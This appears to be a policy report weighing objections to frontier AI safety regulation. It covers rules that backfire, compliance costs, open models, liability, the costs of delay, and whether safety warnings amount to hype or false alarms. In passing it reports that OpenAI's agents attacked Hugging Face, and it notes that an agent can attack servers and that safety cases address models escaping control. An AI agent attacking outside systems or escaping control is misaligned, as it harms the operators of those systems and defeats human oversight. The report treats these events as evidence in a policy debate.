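| Minimum of 0.49 for the application company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the application company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the regulator requires the application company to bring the product to 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it would have reached anyway, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the application company has to make up the whole difference or earn nothing. The application company then makes almost no profit, but still more than if it walked away. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule, and the developer earns more.

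When a rule sets a minimum safety level for both companies, the product is twice as safe as with no rule and both companies earn more. An informal agreement wouldn't achieve this because, unlike the rule, it wouldn't bind them. If the developer voluntarily brought safety to 0.5, the application company would add only another 0.25 and keep the savings, and the developer would earn less than before.

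A regulator can also avoid the backfire by setting the application company's minimum at or above the level that the product would reach without a rule, but that level is hard to know. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also solved 49,686 games in which companies invest in both performance and safety, and the backfire appeared there too.

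Safety falls by only 2% in this example, though it falls further when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. The model isn't based on data, treats safety as a single number that raises revenue, and leaves out rival developers and lawsuits, either of which might keep a developer spending on safety. It therefore doesn't prove that rules on uses fail in practice, but it does give legislators a good reason not to exempt developers when they regulate the companies that build on their AI models.

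### Triggers, thresholds and expiry dates

Legislators who worry about acting too early can write a rule that starts later, covers few companies or expires.

A rule can be written to take effect only after tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. In one version, the developer must then make a safety case, a documented argument that the model won't cause harm or escape control, and must stop development if outside auditors find the argument unconvincing. This answers much of Howard's objection, since nobody has to guess today which models will be dangerous. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) wants AI development to slow down but thinks this is a bad way to do it. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe, so auditors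 would rely on judgement while under great pressure to approve. They might favour some companies or hold a safe model back for too long. A company could also avoid the tests that would reveal a dangerous ability.

A numerical trigger would leave less to judgement. Pachocki has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies, are a poor guide to specific dangers and don't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game such limits. For example, a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would presumably be high.

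Size thresholds, like the one in SB 1047, are even easier to apply, because a developer knows before training how much computing power it will use. They also exempt most small companies. But a company can build a strong model cheaply by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one, so a distilled model might fall below the threshold and still be nearly as capable as the models above it. Howard thought that people could evade any limit on computing power by linking thousands of gaming computers, and that stopping them would require surveillance of private machines. He may be right about smaller models, but the frontier companies now rely on data centres that cost billions of dollars, which a regulator can easily find.

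A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This is the most direct answer to the fear that an early rule will become permanent, but legislators may renew a law out of habit. The US Congress put expiry dates on many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Legislators may also let a useful law lapse because it expires at the height of a boom, and a company that expects this may wait for the law to expire instead of complying properly. An expiry date also doesn't help a start-up that has already closed because of the law. Sunset clauses suit disclosure and incident-reporting rules particularly well, because the reports give legislators evidence for deciding whether to renew the rules.

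### Who pays for compliance?

Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more revenue. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) says that the technology giants have compliance departments larger than entire start-ups. The giants can manage the expense of following different rules in each state, but a start-up may be kept out of the market altogether. Large companies may also help to write the rules. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulatory capture should be expected because a few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks makes the charge of regulatory capture against AI safety rules.

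The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* cites studies that associate the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, with fewer new apps and greater market concentration. But that law covers almost any business that handles personal data, whereas a frontier safety law might cover only a handful of companies.

Estimates of what AI rules would cost are much weaker evidence. The City Journal article says that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. The figures come from *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), but they are the ten-year costs of two different rules under California's consumer privacy law, and neither rule is about frontier safety. The lower figure is based on the state's official assessment of a rule that makes businesses study privacy risks. The higher one is based on the chatbot Grok's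 guess at the hours that a rule on automated decisions would require, after Rinehart asked it to play a compliance officer.

In the official cost estimate for the privacy rule, each business spends 120 hours at $56.40 an hour in the first year, or $6,768. The total is $89 million, $177 million or $354 million, depending on whether a quarter, half or all of 52,326 businesses have to comply. The state's economists averaged these to get $207 million, and assumed that each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much, or $31 million to $62 million.

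These inputs add up to far less than $4 billion. One year at $207 million and nine at $62 million come to $765 million. With nine at $31 million instead, the total is $486 million. Rinehart discounts later costs, which should make his totals even smaller, but he reports $4.4 billion to $7 billion. His official totals for the rule on automated decisions are also about ten times what his inputs produce, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. The $177 billion appears to contain the same mistake. If it were correct, every business would have to spend about 4,500 hours a year on the rule after spending 730 in the first year. Without the mistake, the range would be roughly $0.5 billion to $18 billion over ten years.

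Rinehart also examined one rule that did concern frontier AI, a proposed federal duty to report to the Commerce Department. Officials expected it to apply to at most 15 companies and to take each of them 333 hours a year. The estimates for the first year were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. City Journal quotes only the 1,140 and multiplies the burden by dozens of regulations and tens of thousands of companies. Even 1,140 hours of a lawyer's time, at the $100.61 an hour that California used, would cost about $115,000, or roughly 0.1% of the $100 million in computing power that brought a model under SB 1047. The highest estimate Rinehart found, from the head of a payments company, was $815,500 a year, which is less than 1% of that $100 million.

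Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic", and his complaint about official figures is fair. A 2018 government audit found that agencies had underestimated the burden of one set of forms by as much as $270 million and overestimated another by more than 12 million hours. But chatbots haven't produced anything more reliable. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* used four of them on another bill and got a national cost between billions and low trillions of dollars. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, used a conventional economic model but extrapolated from a Colorado law about discrimination by algorithms. None of these numbers is much help in estimating the cost of testing a frontier model.

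Advocates have two main replies to the objection about cost. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. That would help small companies most. However, it wouldn't shorten a compulsory wait, and a regulator might not trust a safety report written by the model it describes. The other reply is to exempt small companies. In a statement on Anthropic's website in July 2026, Amodei welcomed industry proposals to test only the most capable models and exempt those from start-ups and universities.

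An exemption for small companies protects a ten-person start-up but not a challenger just large enough for the rule to cover. Techdirt (2026) warns that compulsory testing can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. This is the strongest version of the entrenchment objection to rules aimed at frontier models. Regulators could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or charging companies according to revenue. The complaint that state laws conflict is an argument for a single national law rather than for no law.

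### Open models

Open models are also called open-weight models, after the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open models, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatory companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Outsiders can study an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards.

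Howard's version of the argument is more political. People inside an AI company can use the full model, while everyone else gets a restricted service. Howard argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the people with full access will too, and others will try to steal what they can't obtain legally. Westover, who disagrees with Howard about most things, supports the prediction about theft by citing reports that outside researchers got into Anthropic's systems in October 2026. Matthew Petti argued in Reason in September 2026 that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly" and deprive the public of the technology it needs to defend itself.

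Amodei replied in his July statement that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models and that the same tests should apply to open and closed ones. But he thinks open models may be riskier, because their developers can't easily add guardrails, monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release. He also doubts that wide access always helps defenders, since an AI might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

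The comparison with open-source software, which both the letter and Techdirt rely on, is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology. When researchers find a hole in a program, its users can install a patch, and an open model that finds such holes can help defenders fix them. If researchers discover that a model helps people make pathogens, however, they can't patch the copies people have already downloaded or the people a pathogen could infect. Amodei has no measurements to prove his fear either, and he says that testing should settle the question.

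Techdirt finds a real weakness in Amodei's position. Besides testing, he wants the government to crack down on large-scale distillation. If tests catch dangerous models however they were built, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and protects Anthropic from cheaper rivals. Amodei's stated reason is that distillation helps an authoritarian state catch up, so he should defend the crackdown as a policy for the race with China.

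Testing doesn't remove the conflict between openness and safety. If a model fails a safety test, a regulator has to choose between allowing the release of a dangerous model and leaving one company in control of it. Howard is right that keeping the model closed concentrates power. Advocates of keeping it closed should say who would supervise the company and what would stop it from misusing the model.

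### Is existing law enough?

Some opponents of safety rules would rely on the courts instead. Under existing liability law, people can sue a company that harms them by failing to take reasonable care. Liability has advantages over regulation, because no official has to predict the harm, and the company, which knows most about the risk, has to decide how to reduce it.

Liability works poorly for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Courts also act after the damage, and a victim may struggle to prove which model caused it. Howard's version of liability would also give developers little incentive to prevent misuse, because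 he thinks that the person who misuses a general-purpose tool should be liable and its developer should not.

Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own. Regulation and liability can support each other, since a disclosure law would give victims the test results they need in court. For ordinary harms, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot, opponents of new rules may well be right that existing law is enough.

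### What does a delay cost?

The harm from a delay depends on how long people go without a benefit. In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, published in September 2026, Marc Hyden argues that stopping AI development would deprive the country of new medicines and let China pull ahead. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) goes further, claiming that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would scare investors away and might mean superintelligence never arrives. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate existential risk. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) writes that a permanent stop is unlikely because people won't forget such a valuable technology.

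Anthropic provided a small real example in November when it put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to details quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

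The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that starting Anthropic's next model six weeks late postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods with existing models, and the next model gains from that work. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

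Rules that slow the research itself have larger effects. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable.

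| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
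| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power from January 2027 | Very rapid, AI-driven progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate on the project's blog. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide ranges, and he favours a pause himself. But even if the figure for Anthropic's delay is five times too low, the public loses only about two weeks of progress, so lost medicines are a weak reason to object to the delay. Supporters can't say that it gained much time either. Its value depends on whether Anthropic used the six weeks to improve security and alignment.

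The strength of the objection that a safety rule delays benefits depends as much on what the rule delays as on how long the delay lasts. A three-month test before release keeps a finished model from patients and businesses for three months, but the company can continue its research. A waiting period would let the company sell the new model immediately but not use it to build the next one until the period ended. The objection is therefore stronger against tests before release, although a waiting period also delays later models.

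Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and weaker methods to steal. This works only while Chinese developers trail American ones.

### Telling an objection from a dismissal

Four questions help to separate an objection from a dismissal:

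1. Which rule does the speaker mean, and does the complaint fit what that rule requires?
2. If the labels and the remarks about people's motives are left out, does a reason remain?
3. What evidence would change the speaker's mind?
4. Would some change to the rule meet the complaint?

Hyden writes that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would be "the death knell in domestic AI development". The bill, which he describes correctly, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. His opening comparison of AI warnings to the Mayan calendar is irrelevant to the bill, but he also argues that a halt at home would deprive people of medicines and help China. Evidence that China would accept the same limits would weaken his case, and a strict time limit on the pause would address part of it. So he has a real objection, though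 he exaggerates it. The objection doesn't support his further conclusion that companies should regulate themselves, because a law that required only testing or disclosure wouldn't halt development.

On the other side, KatjaGrace writes that "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She attacks nobody's motives, and she argues that badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down by accident, which she wants anyway. But she names no rule, and calling her claim an "obvious pragmatic fact" leaves little room for evidence. Her argument also fails for some rules. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule makes a product less safe without slowing anything, and a ban on open models could give a few companies more power while they work as fast as before. Her claim is much stronger for a rule whose only likely side effect is delay.

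## Have safety advocates damaged their own credibility?

Few legislators can check a technical warning about AI themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the person giving it. Critics give two main reasons for distrust. They say that warnings about AI are advertising, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and that safety advocates have raised so many false alarms that people should stop listening. Either charge can be fair against a particular person's claims, but critics who use it against everyone who asks for a safety rule are judging the proposals by who supports them.

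### Are warnings a form of advertising?

The advertising charge is often called criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and spreads them as warnings. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularized the term. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) welcomed most of the growing literature on technology's problems but objected to critics who took companies' boasts at face value. For example, if a social media company tells advertisers that it can control what people think, a critic who warns the public about mind control is repeating the sales pitch.

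Vinsel used "criti-hype" to accuse critics of believing companies' claims too readily. Others have since used the term to suggest that the industry itself spreads the warnings. Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel by remarking that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign Pull the Plug, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". The first accusation requires evidence that the company's claim was false, while the second requires evidence that the company gains from the fear its warnings create.

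Jones applies the term to Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026. He is right that journalists should have asked Hubinger how he arrived at a 10% chance of extinction. But he writes that none of the industry's warnings, including loss of control, has come to pass, though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than three months earlier. His other examples include Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would soon disappear. Gates was promising a benefit, so his forecast is stronger evidence that technology executives exaggerate benefits than that they exaggerate dangers.

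Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks that people who fear AI and people who promote it share the same mistaken picture of it. In *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024), she called the two groups' rhetoric nearly indistinguishable and wrote that both concentrate on the technology and leave out the people who build it, sell it or suffer from it. Her example was a report for the American government that proposed a legal limit on the computing power used in training. The limit was just above the level of the largest models of the time, so it would not have affected any existing product. In her view, the report drew attention away from harms that were already happening, including the unauthorised use of creative work and the exploitation of the workers who clean up models' output.

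Bender makes a good point about the limit, because a rule that starts just above today's products costs their makers little at first. But it would cost them much more when they wanted to build the next generation, and the same report suggested possible jail time for publishing the weights of powerful models. Few companies would propose such restrictions as a way to advertise. Bender also argues that the fear of losing control of AI depends on a belief that models are about to become conscious, but an agent can attack a company's servers without being conscious.

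In May 2026 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna were still making the case on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Bender complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had jumped from a possibility that scared him to something that was already happening. That is a fair objection to the way many people talk about AI risk.

A more serious accusation is that AI executives use fear to escape regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes it in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. He writes that tobacco companies fought regulation from 1953 by asking for more research into the harm their products were doing. AI executives instead talk about enormous future harms, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

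His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

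These events fit Kayser-Bril's theory, but they also fit a simpler one, that ChatGPT had just alarmed a lot of people, including some executives. He is open about guessing at motives, and qualifies his guesses with "perhaps" and "more likely". If executives were warning of extinction to avoid regulation, they had little success, because the final AI Act gives the makers of the most capable general-purpose models special duties that were not in the Commission's original proposal. He doesn't measure whether the warnings distracted anyone from present harms, and a survey experiment on ordinary readers found no such effect. His best evidence is the broken moratorium, which is a good reason to distrust companies' promises, although an executive might sincerely want a pause only if rivals paused too.

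Warnings could also help a company's sales even if nobody plans it. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market launches that might value them at a trillion dollars. Investors who pay that much want to believe they are buying an extremely powerful technology. Coxon had insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and says a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising".

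His own research gives some reason to doubt that fear sells AI to the public. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other AI advertisements he mentions offer help with organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If talk of extinction attracted customers, companies would presumably use it in their advertisements. Investors might react differently, and researchers could check whether they pay more for shares in AI companies after a prominent warning. Such warnings can also hurt a company, because they encourage legislators to propose licences and a victim's lawyer could use them to show that the company knew about a danger.

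The advertising theory is weakest at explaining warnings from people who have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely (Fortune, 2023). He told a conference that he wished he had a simple solution but was not sure there was one. Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested. Such people may enjoy the attention, and Hanna thinks that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, have lost their way. But that accuses them of being wrong, and a critic has to support that charge by examining their reasons.

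The summary of Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect, describes extinction by AI as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". But the fear is much older than the industry. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) traces the modern version to academics and internet writers, and argues that they inspired the companies rather than the other way round. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI.

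Landau-Taylor accuses advocates of bad judgement rather than dishonesty. They told ambitious people that AI would be immensely powerful, and some of those people set out to build it. He says leading advocates have since regretted their part in this. That is a good reason to ask advocates about the side effects of their next campaign. But he can't show how much more slowly AI would have developed without them, since large technology companies already had commercial reasons to invest in it.

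A warning may be true even if it helps to sell a product. Suppose an electrician tells a homeowner that the wiring is dangerous and offers to replace it for $5,000. If she says this about every house, her opinion is no evidence either way about this one, and the sensible response is to have somebody else inspect the wiring. Likewise, people who distrust AI companies' warnings have a good reason to support compulsory outside testing, because legislators would no longer have to take the companies' word.

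### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

People who accuse safety advocates of crying wolf often start with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The concerns it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam, and it did not mention extinction.

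OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, so the most it hoped for was some time to discuss how to publish such work. The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger and larger versions:

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI said |
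|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | People might misuse the full model |
| May | 345 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Misuse of this version could still change the plan |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | There was "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The first public version of GPT-2 had about 8% as many parameters (the model's weights) as the full one, MIT Technology Review reported. In August, OpenAI had several universities studying topics such as bias and how to detect the model's text, and it described its partners' findings when it released the full model in November. People in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school of international studies,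 showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on.

The misuse that OpenAI feared was therefore possible, but the company had seen no strong sign of it. Nobody can tell whether there would have been more misuse if OpenAI had released everything in February.

Many researchers were annoyed at the time, and The Next Web, a technology news site, collected some of their reactions. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Matt Gardner, another researcher, complained that OpenAI had shown the large model to journalists but not to any researcher he knew of, and accused it of blowing up the story on purpose. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for sending reporters an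 email that mixed news of one model with general worries about the ethics of releasing models, and blamed editors for turning it into headlines about a dangerous AI. Jeremy Howard was more cautious in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He made the case for release but said he was not ready to claim he had the answer.

Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, reports that Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot, and that the makers of GROVER, a similar text generator, held back their largest version. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, reproduced the full GPT-2 but decided not to publish it. Crootof, a law professor, also warned of a "pretext problem", in which an organisation exaggerates a danger to justify self-interested secrecy. OpenAI later gave critics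 some grounds for this suspicion by withholding the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 while selling access to both. Crootof proposes that developers publish what a model can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can criticise a weak reason.

Later accounts mostly leave out OpenAI's doubts. In April 2026, The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and put the latter phrase in quotation marks. The summary has some basis, because OpenAI did hold the model back for fear of misuse, but it makes a hesitant experiment about spam and fake news sound like a confident alarm. Someone who hears it in an argument about human extinction may well assume that OpenAI thought GPT-2 could cause it.

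The story came back in April 2026, when Anthropic, whose founders include several of the people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder argued that this time there was real evidence of danger, since the model had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote that Anthropic had tacked on some guardrails and "once again played the media like a fiddle", and compared the episode to the one in 2019.

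The April warning may have been accurate despite the release. A security flaw stops being useful to attackers once users install a fix, and guardrails can block some kinds of misuse, so the same abilities may have been less dangerous in June than in April. But Marcus can't tell from the outside whether the danger fell or the company just wanted the sales. A company that withholds a model could address this doubt by publishing its conditions for release in advance.

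### The search for failed predictions

Some safety advocates worried early about losing credibility. In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches existential risk at Cambridge, feared that the campaign to alert the public had succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. He worried that by 2028 people might have seen many benefits from AI and some ordinary harms, and that the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the real danger approached. He advised advocates to say clearly that they didn't know the date, and not to antagonise researchers who worked on present harms. Some colleagues replied that AI would keep impressing people, so few would think the warnings had been foolish.

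In 2025 another advocate reviewed earlier panics about technology to see whether the fear of AI fits the pattern. Victorian doctors worried that train travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which did kill people. The advocate found no credible expert who had expected trains or electricity to end the world. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a giant physics experiment, opened in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, and physicists explained why it would not. AI is different because many AI experts share the fear, though they are far from unanimous and those who share it could all be wrong.

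The millennium bug is a more useful comparison. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Warnings about the fault led programmers to spend years repairing it. When very little went wrong, many people concluded that the warnings had been foolish. Countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. A quiet outcome can follow either a false alarm or a successful warning, so observers have to look at what people did in between.

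The same advocate asked Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that clearly qualified. This was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably agreed with the advocate. The replies did include examples of proposed rules that now look far too strict. Some groups had wanted heavy restrictions on models trained with 10^23 operations, and the Center for AI Safety had once proposed banning open models at that level. Developers have since released many models above it without catastrophe.

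Advocates were proposing a precaution, not predicting a disaster, but people reasonably assume that anyone who wants to ban a class of models thinks those models are dangerous. Thresholds like this have probably done more to give advocates a reputation for false alarms than anything OpenAI wrote about GPT-2.

### How many false alarms are too many?

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future, thinks people are too afraid of raising a false alarm. On her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, she discusses the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The boy was lying, but people now use the phrase for anyone who sincerely warns of something that doesn't happen. Suppose losing the flock would be 100 times as bad for the villagers as responding to an alarm. If one alarm in every hundred is real, they break even by responding to them all, so up to 99 false alarms for each real one are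 worth it.

The calculation assumes that the response always works. If the villagers save the flock only half the time, they break even at 49 false alarms for each real one. It also assumes that every response is equally disruptive, but withholding GPT-2 for nine months caused little disruption, and a worldwide pause would cause a great deal. When the possible loss is human extinction, the ratio becomes so large that almost any number of false alarms seems worthwhile, which would excuse someone whose warnings were always wrong. Grace sees this problem and doesn't want to give alarmists unlimited excuses.

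Someone who warns about dangerous AI models needs people to keep heeding the warnings, and false alarms can make them stop. Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be careful, raising the alarm over 20% of harmless models, or careless, raising it over 80% of them. The warner then raises the alarm over three models in a row, and all three prove harmless. A careful warner would do this with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and a careless one with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The listener should therefore lower the chance that the warner is careful from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 51.2), or about 1.5%.

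| Alarms over harmless models | Chance that the warner is careful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

On these figures, three false alarms almost destroy the listener's trust. But the listener should also count the harmless models that the warner did not warn about. A careful warner stays silent about 80% of them and a careless one about 20%, so each silence offsets one false alarm. After three false alarms and three silences, trust is back at 50%. Critics who recall only GPT-2 and Mythos leave out the models that companies released without any such warning. The listener also has to be sure that the models were harmless and that precautions did not prevent any harm.

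Trust falls this quickly because the warner either raises the alarm or says nothing, with no degrees in between. Suppose that each warning had instead put the chance of harm at 5%, while a rival put it at zero. The chance of three uneventful outcomes would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, if the warner was right, and 100% if the rival was. A listener who began with even odds between them should now put the chance that the warner is right at 86 ÷ (86 + 100), or about 46%. A single disaster would prove the rival wrong, whereas it would take about 81 uneventful outcomes to lower the warner's chance of being right to 1.5%.

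The same method works for Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is 10% or zero. If the decade passes safely, the listener's confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Sceptics may find that infuriating, because Hubinger could be badly wrong and lose almost no credibility, and if AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to credit him. Advocates who want people to trust such numbers therefore need to make many smaller predictions that others can score. Grace calls the present habit of denouncing every warning that doesn't come true "insane", and similarly asks for a detailed record of what each person or movement has predicted.

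### GPT-5 and the record of the forecasters

In August 2025 many people decided that the safety advocates had failed such a test. OpenAI had heavily promoted its new model, GPT-5, and Sam Altman said it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely's introduction to his interviews for MIT Technology Review, calls the release something of a letdown. The release had technical bugs, and OpenAI angered users by shutting off its older models, a decision it quickly reversed. Some users felt GPT-5 was a step backward, although it set records on some benchmarks.

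David Sacks declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He wrote that doomers had predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was dynamic and "this could change". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan was less careful and said that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence was "now effectively proven wrong".

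Sacks made a testable claim, and part of it has held up. In November 2026 Dario Amodei still described the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. A close race makes it less likely that one company will dominate, but it doesn't make the models safer, and it may tempt companies to rush their tests. Krishnan's claim had much less support, because one disappointing product couldn't disprove a forecast about 2027, let alone 2030.

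GPT-5 wasn't evidence that progress had slowed. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* noted that GPT-5 fitted the existing exponential trend in METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. It also reported METR's finding that AI agents often wrote code that worked but that programmers couldn't use without further changes, which is a reason to be cautious about such measures.

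Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and found them still committed. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". That is a good reply to Krishnan, but an advocate who uses it can't also cite a near date as the reason to pass a law this year. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on such questions, described how forecast timelines shortened early in 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and by the second half of the year were longer than before those models appeared. People should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but swings of this size are a reason not to build a law around any single date.

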